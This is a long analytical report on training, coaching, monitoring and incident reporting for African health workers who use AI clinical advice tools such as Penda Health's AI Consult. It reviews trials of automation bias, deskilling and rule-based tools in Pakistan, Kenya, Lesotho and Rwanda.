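Much of the rest of the training can draw on errors that local clinicians have already met, such as AI Consult's assessment of an oxygen reading without accounting for Nairobi's altitude. The most time should go to cases where the AI endorsed a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. Learners need to practise with AI answers that agree with their own mistakes, because they will be least inclined to check those answers.

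A dosing exercise could present a clinical officer at a small hospital who admits a 12 kg two-year-old with severe pneumonia. The learner writes a treatment plan before seeing the AI's advice. The instructor then hands out that advice, which is to give oxygen if the child's saturation is low, start ampicillin at 50 mg/kg (600 mg) every six hours, and add gentamicin at 7.5 mg/kg (90 mg) every eight hours. The learner has to accept, change or reject each item and cite the page of the national guideline that supports the decision.

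The daily gentamicin dose is too high. The usual dose is 7.5 mg/kg once a day, which is 90 mg for this child, but the child would get 270 mg a day. Too much gentamicin can damage the kidneys and hearing. The 7.5 mg/kg figure and the multiplication are both correct, so a learner who checks only the arithmetic will approve the dose. To find the error, the learner has to look up how often the drug should be given.

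The instructor can use the plan each learner wrote beforehand to see why they missed the error. If the learner first wrote "once a day" and then changed it to match the AI, that is automation bias. If the learner wrote "every eight hours" or left the interval blank, they lack clinical knowledge, and an hour with the dosing tables will probably help more than another hour on the limits of LLMs. Half the class should get a version of the advice with the correct interval, and nobody should know which version they have. Otherwise learners soon work out that the advice always contains a mistake and that they can pass by objecting to everything.

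*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a similarly structured 2026 pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then did an exercise with a chatbot built into a web application. African colleges with few computers or internet connections could do the same on paper, using printed AI answers.

### What evaluations of training have measured

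Woods, Lyons and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers*, found 27 studies that evaluated such courses, with about 2,160 learners between them. They list none as set in Africa. They sorted the results with the Kirkpatrick-Barr scale, which runs from what learners thought of a course up to whether patients benefited from it:

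| Level | Result | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learners' reactions to the course | 19 |
| 2a | Changes in attitudes or perceptions, including confidence | 21 |
| 2b | Gains in knowledge or skills | 6 |
| 3 | Changes in behaviour at work | 2 |
| 4a | Changes in how an organisation delivers care | 0 |
| 4b | Benefits to patients | 0 |

No study measured a benefit to patients. Two studies, one with 15 learners and the other with three, reported gains at level 3. The learners whose behaviour changed had gone on to do AI research, start projects at work, or take up internships and doctorates. Neither result concerns whether clinicians checked AI advice more carefully, which limits the relevance of these gains to safe use.

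Not all of the six studies that found gains in knowledge or skills tested the kind needed to oversee AI. In one, radiology residents learned to program and train their own image-reading models, a skill that a clinical officer has no use for in a consultation.

Some of the changes in attitude could work against safety. Woods and colleagues report that the courses made participants more willing to use AI and less concerned about it. This helps a hospital trying to get a good tool adopted, but a health worker who leaves a course less worried and no better at spotting errors may check less than before. Most evaluations measured confidence with unvalidated scales, so they could not have detected this.

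The content of the courses helps to explain the results. Two-thirds included an introduction to AI, but only a third covered safe clinical use and critical appraisal, and 44% lasted less than a week. Longer courses can be hard to complete. In a 12-week online course in Germany, 28 of 93 learners finished, and an understaffed clinic is unlikely to do better.

The research designs were weak too. Woods and colleagues rated eight of the 27 studies as high quality. Most studies compared the same people before and after a course, or only asked them afterwards, and none randomly assigned people to training or no training. The review's search ended in August 2024, so it missed later work on LLMs. The field has still grown since 2021, when *Artificial Intelligence Education Programs for Health Care Professionals* (Charow, Jeyakumar and colleagues) found that only five of 41 papers reported any evaluation,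 and that none of the five looked at behaviour.

### Two trials in Pakistan

Supporters and critics of training cite the same two randomised trials from the Lahore University of Management Sciences. One tested access to an LLM, and the other tested the effect of planting errors in an LLM's advice.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of access to GPT-4o. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 58 physicians worked through up to six written cases in 75 minutes. All could use the usual online resources, and some also had GPT-4o. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case.

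These percentages are physicians' scores for diagnostic reasoning, not the share of patients they diagnosed correctly. According to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), graders gave points for three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the top diagnosis and the next steps. LLMs are very good at listing such findings, so part of the gain may come from physicians who gave fuller answers but would have reached the same diagnosis anyway.

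GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians must have ignored or only partly followed some of its good advice, much as Penda's clinicians did. But the university (LUMS) reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. According to Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. Human checking is useful in such cases if clinicians can recognise them at the time.

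*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the planted-error trial, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six cases between June and August 2025 and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. In the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the investigators described the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and said trained doctors should be able to identify them. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

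Physicians who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group chose the right top diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the unaltered-advice group.

The averages understate how far scores fell when the advice was flawed, because the group that received flawed advice got unaltered advice in half its cases. If those physicians did as well as the other group on the unaltered cases, they scored about 62% on the flawed ones, about 23 points below the other group.

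It is unclear how much of that drop is due to automation bias. Suppose a physician would score 62% without AI and 85% with good AI advice. If this physician spots every planted error and ignores the bad advice, the score still falls from 85% to 62%, because the physician no longer has good advice to use. Bad advice can also push physicians below what they would score alone, but measuring that requires a group working without AI, which this trial did not have. The unaided physicians in the access trial cannot serve as that group. Physicians in that trial averaged only 71.4% even with an LLM, so either the participants or the cases were probably quite different.

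An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives stronger evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The loss of correct advice can hardly explain a score that low, unless these readers could barely read a mammogram on their own. Experience gave only partial protection, as very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

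### Why neither trial measures training

Every physician in both trials, including those in the comparison groups, had completed the 20-hour training. The access trial therefore shows what an LLM adds for trained physicians, and the planted-error trial shows how flawed advice affects them, but neither shows the effect of the training itself. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points to the planted errors, which would mean the training gave substantial protection, or they might have lost the same 14 points, which would mean it gave none.

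Accounts of the trials often miss this, whether they argue for training or doubt its value. LUMS concludes from the access trial that training in how to evaluate AI is essential, and the paper's abstract makes a similar claim. CW Pakistan's *LUMS Faculty Research On AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis Published In Nature Health Journal* (2026) calls training a prerequisite for safe adoption. The newsletter AI-Rx takes the planted-error trial as proof that education cannot fix automation bias. It also attributes the 14-point loss to "AI exposure", although the comparison group also had ChatGPT.

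A more careful argument for training compares the access trial with an American one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians given GPT-4 but not taught how to prompt it scored 76%, against 74% for those without GPT-4. Trained physicians in Pakistan gained 27.5 points, so the course may explain the larger gain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cautiously raises this possibility, and it could be right. But the Pakistani physicians scored only 43% unaided, which left them far more room to improve than the Americans had. The trials also used different models, and their cases may have differed in difficulty.

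A trial of training would randomly assign clinicians to an AI literacy course or another course of the same length. The most useful comparison would be a refresher on diagnosis and dosing, which would show whether AI literacy protects patients better than ordinary clinical knowledge does. Both groups would then judge the same cases, some with sound AI advice, some with flawed advice and some with none. The researchers would count how often clinicians rejected flawed advice and how often they rejected sound advice, then repeat the test six months later to see whether the effect lasted.

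This need not be a large study. Suppose clinicians without the course reject 40% of wrong advice, as the Kenyan officers did, and that a worthwhile course would raise this to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group has to judge about this many wrong recommendations:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

If each clinician makes five judgments, those judgments are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgments, the number needed per group rises by a factor of 1.8 to about 170, or 34 clinicians. The same university has already run a trial of about that size, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which recruited 72 trained physicians. Warning cues raised scores by 7.6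 points.

Showing that training helps patients would be far harder. Only about 4% of the red alerts in the Kenyan trial were unsafe, so an officer would have to see about 120 alerts to encounter five unsafe ones, and most of those would do the patient no lasting harm whatever the officer did. Even the Kenyan trial was too small to detect a modest effect of the tool itself, and training people to use the tool better would probably have a smaller effect. Ministries will have to decide about training based on tests like the one above.

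### From Pakistani physicians to African clinical officers

Qazi expects the results of the access trial to apply to other countries with similar constraints, though he wants other researchers to repeat the trial with different AI models. Pakistan resembles much of Africa in its shortage of specialists and heavy patient loads. However, all the participants had medical degrees, which clinical officers and CHWs do not have.

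This difference probably makes both effects larger, because someone who knows less medicine has more to gain from good advice and is less likely to notice bad advice. The mammogram experiment is consistent with this. If so, an average gain in a trial of clinical officers could hide more serious harm in the minority of cases where the AI is wrong. This is a prediction, though, and the Kenyan trial found no sign of such harm.

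The work also differed. The physicians in Pakistan had about as much time per case as a Penda officer has per patient, but they received the history and findings in writing. An officer has to get these from the patient and type them in, a step that written cases can't test. The physicians could also choose whether to look at ChatGPT's advice, while AI Consult displays its red alerts automatically.

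Half the cases in the flawed-advice group contained an error, and people who see that many mistakes may become suspicious. Harmful advice was far rarer at Penda, and newer models will probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did. Fewer mistakes are good for patients, but they also give officers less practice at finding errors and more reason to stop looking. The effect of a 20-hour course at the start of a job may therefore wear off just as the officer comes to trust the tool, so the six-month retest is the most important part of any trial in African clinics.

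## Coaching, monitoring and incident reporting inside clinics

If the effect of a course wears off as health workers come to trust a tool, their clinic has to help them maintain their judgement in daily work. It also has to give the tool usable records, monitor how staff use its advice and find out when patients are harmed. Penda Health took on these tasks when it introduced the traffic-light version of AI Consult in early 2025. Korom and colleagues compared visits to 57 clinicians who had the tool with visits to 49 who did not, across 15 Nairobi clinics.

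The study's total of 39,849 visits seems to contain a copying error. Its tables list 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, which add up to 39,579. OpenAI's account of the study, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), gives the first number as 20,859, with two digits swapped, and that figure produces the total of 39,849. The difference is too small to matter for the results.

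### Notes the tool can use

Penda has recorded patient visits in a cloud-based EMR since 2017, but AI Consult can use only what the clinician has typed, and the notes often lacked detail. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed visits from 2024 and found that 23% of clinicians' first notes were totally inadequate or needed significant improvement. Reviewers had a safety concern about 14% of the high-quality notes, 35% of the acceptable ones, 58% of those needing significant improvement and 63% of the totally inadequate ones. Part of this difference may come from the method, since a reviewer, like an LLM, cannot tell from a note whether the clinician skipped an examination or only failed to record it.

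Some Penda clinicians were used to writing up visits afterwards, so a patient could collect medicines before the clinician had entered them and seen any alert. Penda coached these clinicians to type their notes during the visit and wait for the tool's response before sending the patient on. For some, this was a major change in how they worked.

The tool also has to answer quickly. Penda staff who sat in with clinicians at every clinic found that replies were arriving too late, a problem testing had not revealed. The EMR was now sending many requests at once, which slowed each one. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also chose speed over the better answers that slower reasoning models can give on hard cases. Obong’o and colleagues point out that Penda has better infrastructure than most Kenyan facilities, so delays could well be longer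 elsewhere.

Records in public clinics are often incomplete. *Completeness of Paper-Based Clinical Records as a Dimension of Clinical Record Quality*, a study of South African public hospitals, cites research suggesting that 30% to 70% of clinical records in sub-Saharan Africa could be incomplete, and reports that record-keeping in the region is still largely on paper. The range is wide partly because researchers define "incomplete" differently. Some count a record as incomplete if any value is missing, while others measure the share of fields that staff have filled in.

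Buying computers does not solve the problem of missing data. *Factors Influencing Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Systems*, a study of 50 health facilities in Rwanda, compares its results with earlier work in Kenya and Ethiopia. In Kenya, Muthee and colleagues found at least one missing value in 31% of paper forms and 32% of electronic records. In an Ethiopian HIV programme, paper records were 78% complete and electronic ones 76%. Measuring missing data and telling staff about it seems to have helped more. When assessors returned to 27 of the Kenyan facilities, missing data had fallen to 13%.

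Some public facilities keep good records. *Evaluation of Health Management Information System data quality and information use* reports that HIV patients' charts in the Ethiopian town of Jimma were 96.2% complete. But its checklist mostly covered items such as phone number, district and date of last visit. A chart can be complete by that measure and still contain very little information that would help an LLM determine why the patient has come in today. HIV care has also attracted heavy investment. *Development of novel composite data quality scores to evaluate facility-level data quality* drew its sample from about 700 Kenyan facilities with EMRs and examined the systems that support HIV programmes. Those facilities may still use paper registers for other patients, such as children with fever.

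Where staff write on paper first, the delay before data entry can be enough to rule out a tool like AI Consult. *Root causes of COVID-19 data backlogs* found that vaccination staff in Kenya, Senegal, Tanzania and parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo filled in paper registers, which someone entered into the digital system later, sometimes in another town. In Malawian newborn units, moving data entry onto the ward cut the median delay from 49 days to 6, according to *Neonatal inpatient dataset for small and sick newborn care*. That is a big improvement for a dataset that staff compile after the baby has gone home, but six days is still too late for advice on treating the baby.

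### From training to coaching

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians on 30 January 2025. During the first month, the induction period, these clinicians had initial training but no organised follow-up. Penda used the month to fix the software. Besides replying slowly, the tool sometimes failed to run when it should have, and OpenAI reports that the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda does not routinely take.

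Penda's main measure of use was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last AI response was still red for at least one part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the treatment. A visit counts if the officer acknowledges the alert and changes nothing, but not if an edit turns the response yellow or green.

The EMR also ran AI Consult on the other half's visits without showing those clinicians anything, as in a silent trial, so Penda could calculate what share of their visits would have ended in red. At the start, the share was nearly the same in both groups, at 35–40%. Clinicians with the tool were mostly ignoring its red alerts. Penda's managers read the alerts, found them generally sound and decided that training had not been enough.

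From 1 March, Penda gave clinicians more support in using the tool. Each clinic had a peer champion, a respected colleague who showed others how to use it and coached them one to one. At teaching sessions, clinical leaders discussed real visits in which a clinician had improved care by acting on a red alert. Penda also told every clinician with the tool their own left-in-red rate and which tenth of their colleagues it placed them in, and many were surprised. It publicly recognised the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

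By the end of the study on 18 April, the left-in-red rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool and was still about 40% among those without it. The tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates went from 20% or less to zero, but the tenth with the highest rates slipped back towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that this last group had stopped engaging with the tool. More emails about their ranking are unlikely to re-engage them, so a supervisor would have to find out whether they disagree with the alerts, can't keep up with them or don't read them.

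### How much did the coaching add?

To see whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The table gives the relative reduction in errors among clinicians who had the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Induction month | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
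| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the main period, the treatment figure equals about seven fewer visits with an error per 100, from a starting point of about 57.

Korom and colleagues treat the difference between the columns as evidence that coaching works. However, the intervals overlap, and a rough test based on them gives a p-value of about 0.07 for treatment and 0.18 for diagnosis. Only history-taking reaches the usual threshold, at about 0.04, and none of these calculations accounts for each clinician contributing many visits. Treatment and diagnosis were probably better in the coached period, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

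Even if the improvement is real, it can't all be credited to coaching. The software was faster and more reliable in March than in February, when red alerts did not always appear properly on the screen. Clinicians had also had a month to get used to it. To separate these effects, a clinic chain could introduce coaching at half its sites first, with the same software everywhere. Such a study would need ratings of about 5,300 visits, roughly the number physicians rated here, assuming that coaching accounts for the whole difference in treatment errors and making the same allowance for clustering as the later trial.

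For investigations, however, the reduction was slightly smaller with coaching than without, possibly because the alerts about tests were less informative. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment alert was left red, 54% where it was left yellow and 34% where it was left green. For investigations, the figures were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the colour did not predict whether physicians would find an error. Coaching staff to heed such alerts is unlikely to help patients. A clinic should check whether each type of alert predicts errors before asking staff to respond to more of them.

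OpenAI sells the model inside AI Consult. It also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, selected the physicians who rated the notes and advised on the tool's development. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. Blinding the raters protects against the most obvious bias, but not against bias from the length of the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), and a fuller note can look like better care. The company's statement that model performance is "no longer the limiting factor" also suits a firm that sells models, though the record of ignored alerts gives it some support.

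### When a low score means obedience

A clinician can lower their left-in-red rate by following every recommendation the tool makes, even a bad one, because the alert then clears. The rate can also count good care against a clinician. One Penda clinician complained that the tool showed red for injections "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". If that account is right, the injection was justified, but leaving it in place raised the clinician's rate.

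| What happened | Effect on the left-in-red score | What a clinic should want |
|---|---|---|
| Sound alert, clinician acted on it | Better | Better |
| Sound alert, clinician left it | Worse | Worse |
| Unsound alert, clinician left it | Worse | Better |
| Unsound alert, clinician acted on it | Better | Worse |

How much this matters depends on how often the alerts are wrong. In the later trial, the panel found 4.2% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. At that rate, if about 35% of visits begin with a red alert, a clinician with perfect judgement would leave one or two visits in every 100 in red. The physicians' ratings suggest a higher figure, since they found no treatment error in 32% of the visits left in red for treatment and no diagnostic error in 54% of those left in red for diagnosis. Some of those alerts may have been harmless suggestions that a busy officer could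 reasonably skip.

On either estimate, it was sensible to push clinicians down from 40%, but not all the way to zero. The tenth of Penda's clinicians who reached zero may be excellent or may have stopped questioning the tool's advice, and their scores would be the same in either case.

Some of the improvement may have come from clinicians learning, over weeks of clearing one LLM's alerts, to write notes that LLMs rate highly. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate the notes, it found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% when physicians rated them. The paper raises Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. GPT-4.1 may also be a more consistent rater than tired physicians, who often disagreed with each other.

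Clinics could keep monitoring the left-in-red rate to spot problems but stop using it to rank people. Clinicians who leave an alert in red could record the reason in the EMR with one tap: the medicine is out of stock, the tool misread the record, the patient refused, or the clinician disagrees. Each month, a physician would read random samples of visits where a red alert was left and visits where one was cleared, without seeing the clinician's name. From these reviews, the clinic would report the share of sound alerts that clinicians acted on and the share of unsound ones that they rejected. It should recognise people who do well on both.

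The sample should include some green visits too, because the left-in-red rate doesn't count errors in them. Reviewing 40 records a month from each of Penda's 16 clinics, at five minutes a record, would take a physician about 53 hours a month. Penda could probably spare the time, but a single public health centre could not, so a county or district team would have to review the records for several centres.

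Each clinician will see too few unsound alerts to be scored fairly. For example, a 50% rejection rate could mean that a clinician saw only two in a month and rejected one. Clinics should calculate this rate for the whole site and use individual cases for teaching. Peer champions could present good rejections at the same sessions where they now present good acceptances.

### Incident reports

Routine samples will rarely include a serious incident, so clinics also need a way for staff to report one. Penda has had a patient safety reporting system since 2020. Any staff member can file a report, even about a mistake that did no harm, and many reports come from the customer service team, who hear from patients by phone. The quality team reviews each case. For the 2025 study, reviewers assessed whether there had been a lapse in care, how serious it was, and whether AI Consult had contributed to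 the harm or could have reduced it.

Staff filed 12 reports during the study:

| Reviewers' finding | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| An alert might have prevented or reduced harm, but the clinician didn't see it or didn't act on it | 3 | 3 |
| The tool failed to suggest anything safer | 3 | – |
| The tool could not have helped, for example because the notes lacked the necessary detail | 1 | 2 |
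| Total | 7 | 5 |

Two of these patients died. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had AI Consult. The tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this happened early in the induction month, when alerts were not reliably visible and the EMR did not yet record acknowledgements. To investigate a case like this, people need a record of what the clinician had typed, what appeared on the screen and when, whether the clinician opened it, and which version of the model and its instructions was running, so a clinic has to set up that record before it switches the tool on.

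The other was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The hidden copy of AI Consult had raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs. Running a tool silently is a good way to test it, but a clinic that does so should decide beforehand whether anyone will look at the hidden alerts in time to help the patient.

Reviewers found no evidence that the tool's advice had caused harm in any of the 12 cases, but this is limited evidence of safety. With no such cases in 20,589 visits, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 6,900, even if staff reported every case. At Penda's volume, that would mean one patient harmed every week or two. Staff also can't report a harm they never hear about or don't connect with the tool. The physicians who rated notes found treatment errors in about half of all visits, while staff filed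 about three reports per 10,000 visits, so most errors go unreported, with or without AI.

Patients may be content even when they leave with an unnecessary antibiotic, so their reactions are a poor substitute for monitoring. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

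### Who can switch the tool off

Reports are useful only if someone can act on them. The later trial had a safety board that could recommend stopping the study. The board held scheduled reviews, including an early one after the first 1,000 patients, and Agweyu and colleagues had to report serious adverse events to it within 48 hours. A board like this disbands when the study ends, but the tool may stay in use for years and its vendor may change the model. In their earlier safety review, Agweyu and colleagues therefore call for the kind of lasting surveillance that health systems use for new medicines.

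In routine use, a clinic should name one senior clinician who can turn the tool off the same day, without waiting for a committee or the software company, and a deputy for nights and holidays. The IT manager should know how to turn it off. AI Consult is easy to control because the EMR can enable or disable it for each login.

Restricting a tool or undoing a change is sometimes better than switching it off completely. If the tool starts giving wrong doses for newborns after an update, the clinic could go back to the previous instructions or hide only the advice for newborns. Running the tool silently for a few days would let the quality team see whether a repair has worked. The clinic would be sensible to write down beforehand what would trigger each step, such as a single death that may be linked to the advice, or three similar errors in a week. After an incident, managers who have spent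 months persuading staff to trust the tool may be slow to doubt it themselves. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon and AI researcher who had no part in the trial, is quoted by Michigan Public warning that approved AI can still do harm and "oversight has to stay active".

Clinics also lose access to the AI tool during power cuts and network failures, not only when they choose to switch it off. How well they manage depends on how well their clinicians have kept up the skills to work without it.

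### Learning and deskilling

At the start of the 2025 study, AI Consult's first response was red for at least one part of the record in 45% of visits where the clinician had the tool. By the end this had fallen to 35%, while the rate for clinicians without the tool stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Changes to the alert thresholds can't easily explain the difference, because the same software was running silently for the comparison group. The improvement also doesn't seem to come only from alerts about the history leading to better treatment later in the same visit, because first responses about the history itself improved too.

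It is less certain what the clinicians learned. They probably became better at medicine and also learned what to type to keep the screen green. Some of the gain came while managers were sending out rankings, and it might fade once the rankings stop.

The study's larger limitation is that it could not detect deskilling, because the tool was on the whole time. Agweyu and colleagues raise this risk in the trial report and cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors at four centres in Poland had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, before and after it was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

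The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. It still tests deskilling more directly than anything from Penda, because it measured what doctors could do unaided. Obong'o and colleagues did not examine dependence on the first version of AI Consult, and they note that very little research covers what happens when a clinic removes such a tool.

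The two tools may also affect skill differently. AI that marks a growth while the doctor is looking for it does part of the searching. AI Consult comments only after the officer has written something, so the officer has to think first. That protection is weaker if officers start to write a hasty first attempt and rely on the tool to catch what they missed. An early version showed nothing when it had no objection, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, which shows how soon people begin to rely on the tool's approval. Penda added the green tick so that clinicians could move on, and this saved time.

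Penda already has what it needs to test whether the tool leads to lasting learning or deskilling. It could hide the alerts from a random group of experienced users for two weeks while the tool keeps running in the background, then compare their first responses with those of clinicians who have never used it. Fewer red alerts among the experienced users would suggest lasting learning, and more would suggest deskilling. Physicians would also need to rate some of the notes, in case clinicians have only learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts. Someone should monitor the hidden alerts for emergencies.

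### Why the later trial found no clear patient benefit

The randomised trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the coached period ended, and did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues report adding no incentives or enforcement to promote use of the tool. This may suggest, but does not establish, that the tool helps patients only when a clinic coaches its staff.

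The two studies mostly agree. Physicians rated notes higher when clinicians had the tool, but patients did not clearly do better in either study. In the first study, Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

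Arithmetic explains much of the gap between better notes and unchanged outcomes. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients, so most of these errors had no consequence that the trial could count. Suppose, generously, that every failure came from a treatment error and that the tool prevented one error in eight, as it did with coaching. Failures would then fall from 2.0% to 1.75%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, each group would need about

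(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.0175 × 0.9825) ÷ (0.02 − 0.0175)² ≈ 46,000 patients

or 92,000 in total. With the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician, the number rises to about 138,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave a similar figure of about 139,000 in the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, though his calculation may rest on different assumptions. The trial was less than a tenth of that size and was designed to detect a halving of failures, which a tool that prevents one treatment error in eight could hardly achieve, with or without coaching.

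The comparison group may also have been unusually good. Penda's clinicians had received audits and feedback for years, and an earlier rule-based system, together with other quality work, had raised their adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. All of them had been able to use the first version of AI Consult. The trial also randomised clinicians afresh, so some of the control group had probably just used the new version for 11 weeks. Anything they learned from it would shrink the difference between the groups. Clinicians may also have learned from colleagues who had the tool, and one in the earlier study described a "ripple effect" on the notes of colleagues without it. But that effect can't have been large, because the rate of first responses in red barely changed in the group without the tool.

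Weaker engagement may still have contributed. In the coached study, visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the extra time came mostly in visits where the tool ran many times. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. This may mean that officers in the trial dealt with the alerts less thoroughly, although the two studies may have measured time differently. The panel also found that officers fully followed only a fifth of red alerts, which likewise suggests weaker engagement.

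Coaching may therefore plausibly explain some of the difference in how clinicians used the tool, but it does little to explain why no benefit to patients was found. A clinic that copies Penda's coaching can reasonably hope for fewer errors in its records. It should also plan for three extra minutes per visit, which adds up to an hour and a half a day for a clinician who sees 30 patients.

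## Tools designed for users with little training

A CHW in a mountain village lacks the diploma, on-site colleagues and coaching from managers that Penda's clinical officers have. Some developers have therefore built tools that display a fixed set of questions and permit only a few actions, to reduce how much the user has to judge. The tools with the best trial evidence in Africa follow rules that people wrote in advance and do not use AI, so the same answers always produce the same advice. Their results still help to show how far good design can make up for a lack of training.

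### What the user still has to know

In Lesotho, CHWs use a tablet app to treat high blood pressure and diabetes in people's homes. Staehelin, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Community Health Workers With Scripted Medicine*, describe how its developers turned treatment guidelines into steps. The app lists the visits that are due, takes the CHW through the questions in order and displays an alert when the patient needs a professional. Software like this can also hide a drug from the screen if the patient has reported not tolerating it. A chatbot leaves nearly all of this to the user:

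| Task | Fixed-question tool | Open-ended chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Open the next visit on the list | Recognise that there is a question to ask |
| Giving information | Measure and enter what the screen requests | Decide which findings matter and describe them |
| Checking the advice | Notice a reading that can't be right | Judge whether the advice is true and fits local guidelines |
| Acting | Give one of a few permitted treatments and explain it | Work out the drug, dose and supply, or whether to refer |
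| Recognising limits | Notice that the patient has a problem the questions don't cover | Notice that a fluent answer is a guess |

The work in the left-hand column requires less clinical knowledge, but it still takes skill. To measure blood pressure properly, the community health worker (CHW) has to choose the right cuff, have the patient sit silently for five minutes with both feet on the floor, and take three readings a minute apart. If the CHW skips the five-minute rest, the app will apply the correct rule to an inaccurate reading.

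The CHW also has to explain a diagnosis and persuade people to be tested. Staehelin and colleagues found that putting all of this on the screen would clutter the app too much, so they wrote nine scripts for the conversations and taught them through role play. The ten CHWs in the pilot soon adapted them. Instead of registering a household with everyone present, they asked the others to leave, because the questions covered HIV status. The app had no rule about this, but the CHWs knew their neighbours well enough to see the problem.

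### Four trials of rule-based tools

Reports of four trials in Lesotho and Rwanda appeared in 2026. None of the tools is AI.

| Trial | Design | Users | Training | Supervision | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho, high blood pressure | 103 villages, randomised; 547 patients | Lay CHWs with 6 weeks of basic training | 1 week, plus 2 days on treatment | Remote monitoring; monthly meetings at a health facility | Blood pressure controlled in 58%, against 48% with referral |
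| Lesotho, HIV (VITAL) | 18 clinics, randomised; 5,770 patients | Nurses | Hours not given in the main text | Routine clinic management | 77.9% in care with the virus suppressed, against 74.3% |
| Rwanda, screening for four diseases | Before and after; 3,060 patients screened with the tool | 600 lay CHWs | Trainers taught the CHWs; hours not given in the main text | Records shared with health centres | Referrals down from 59.2% to 44.9% |
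| Rwanda, antibiotics for children | 32 health centres, not randomised; 47,822 consultations | Nurses with basic to advanced qualifications | 2-day clinical refresher, plus 1 day on the tool | Mentoring, with dashboards comparing health centres | Antibiotics for 24.5% of children, against 70.5% |

At seven hours a day, the Lesotho CHWs had about 49 hours of training, more than twice the length of the AI course physicians took in Pakistan. The training may have been longer, because the trial's protocol, *Community-based management of arterial hypertension and cardiovascular risk factors*, schedules two weeks for the first part. A narrow tool let people with no medical education learn one clinical task in days or weeks, but it did not make the training short.

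### Treating high blood pressure at home

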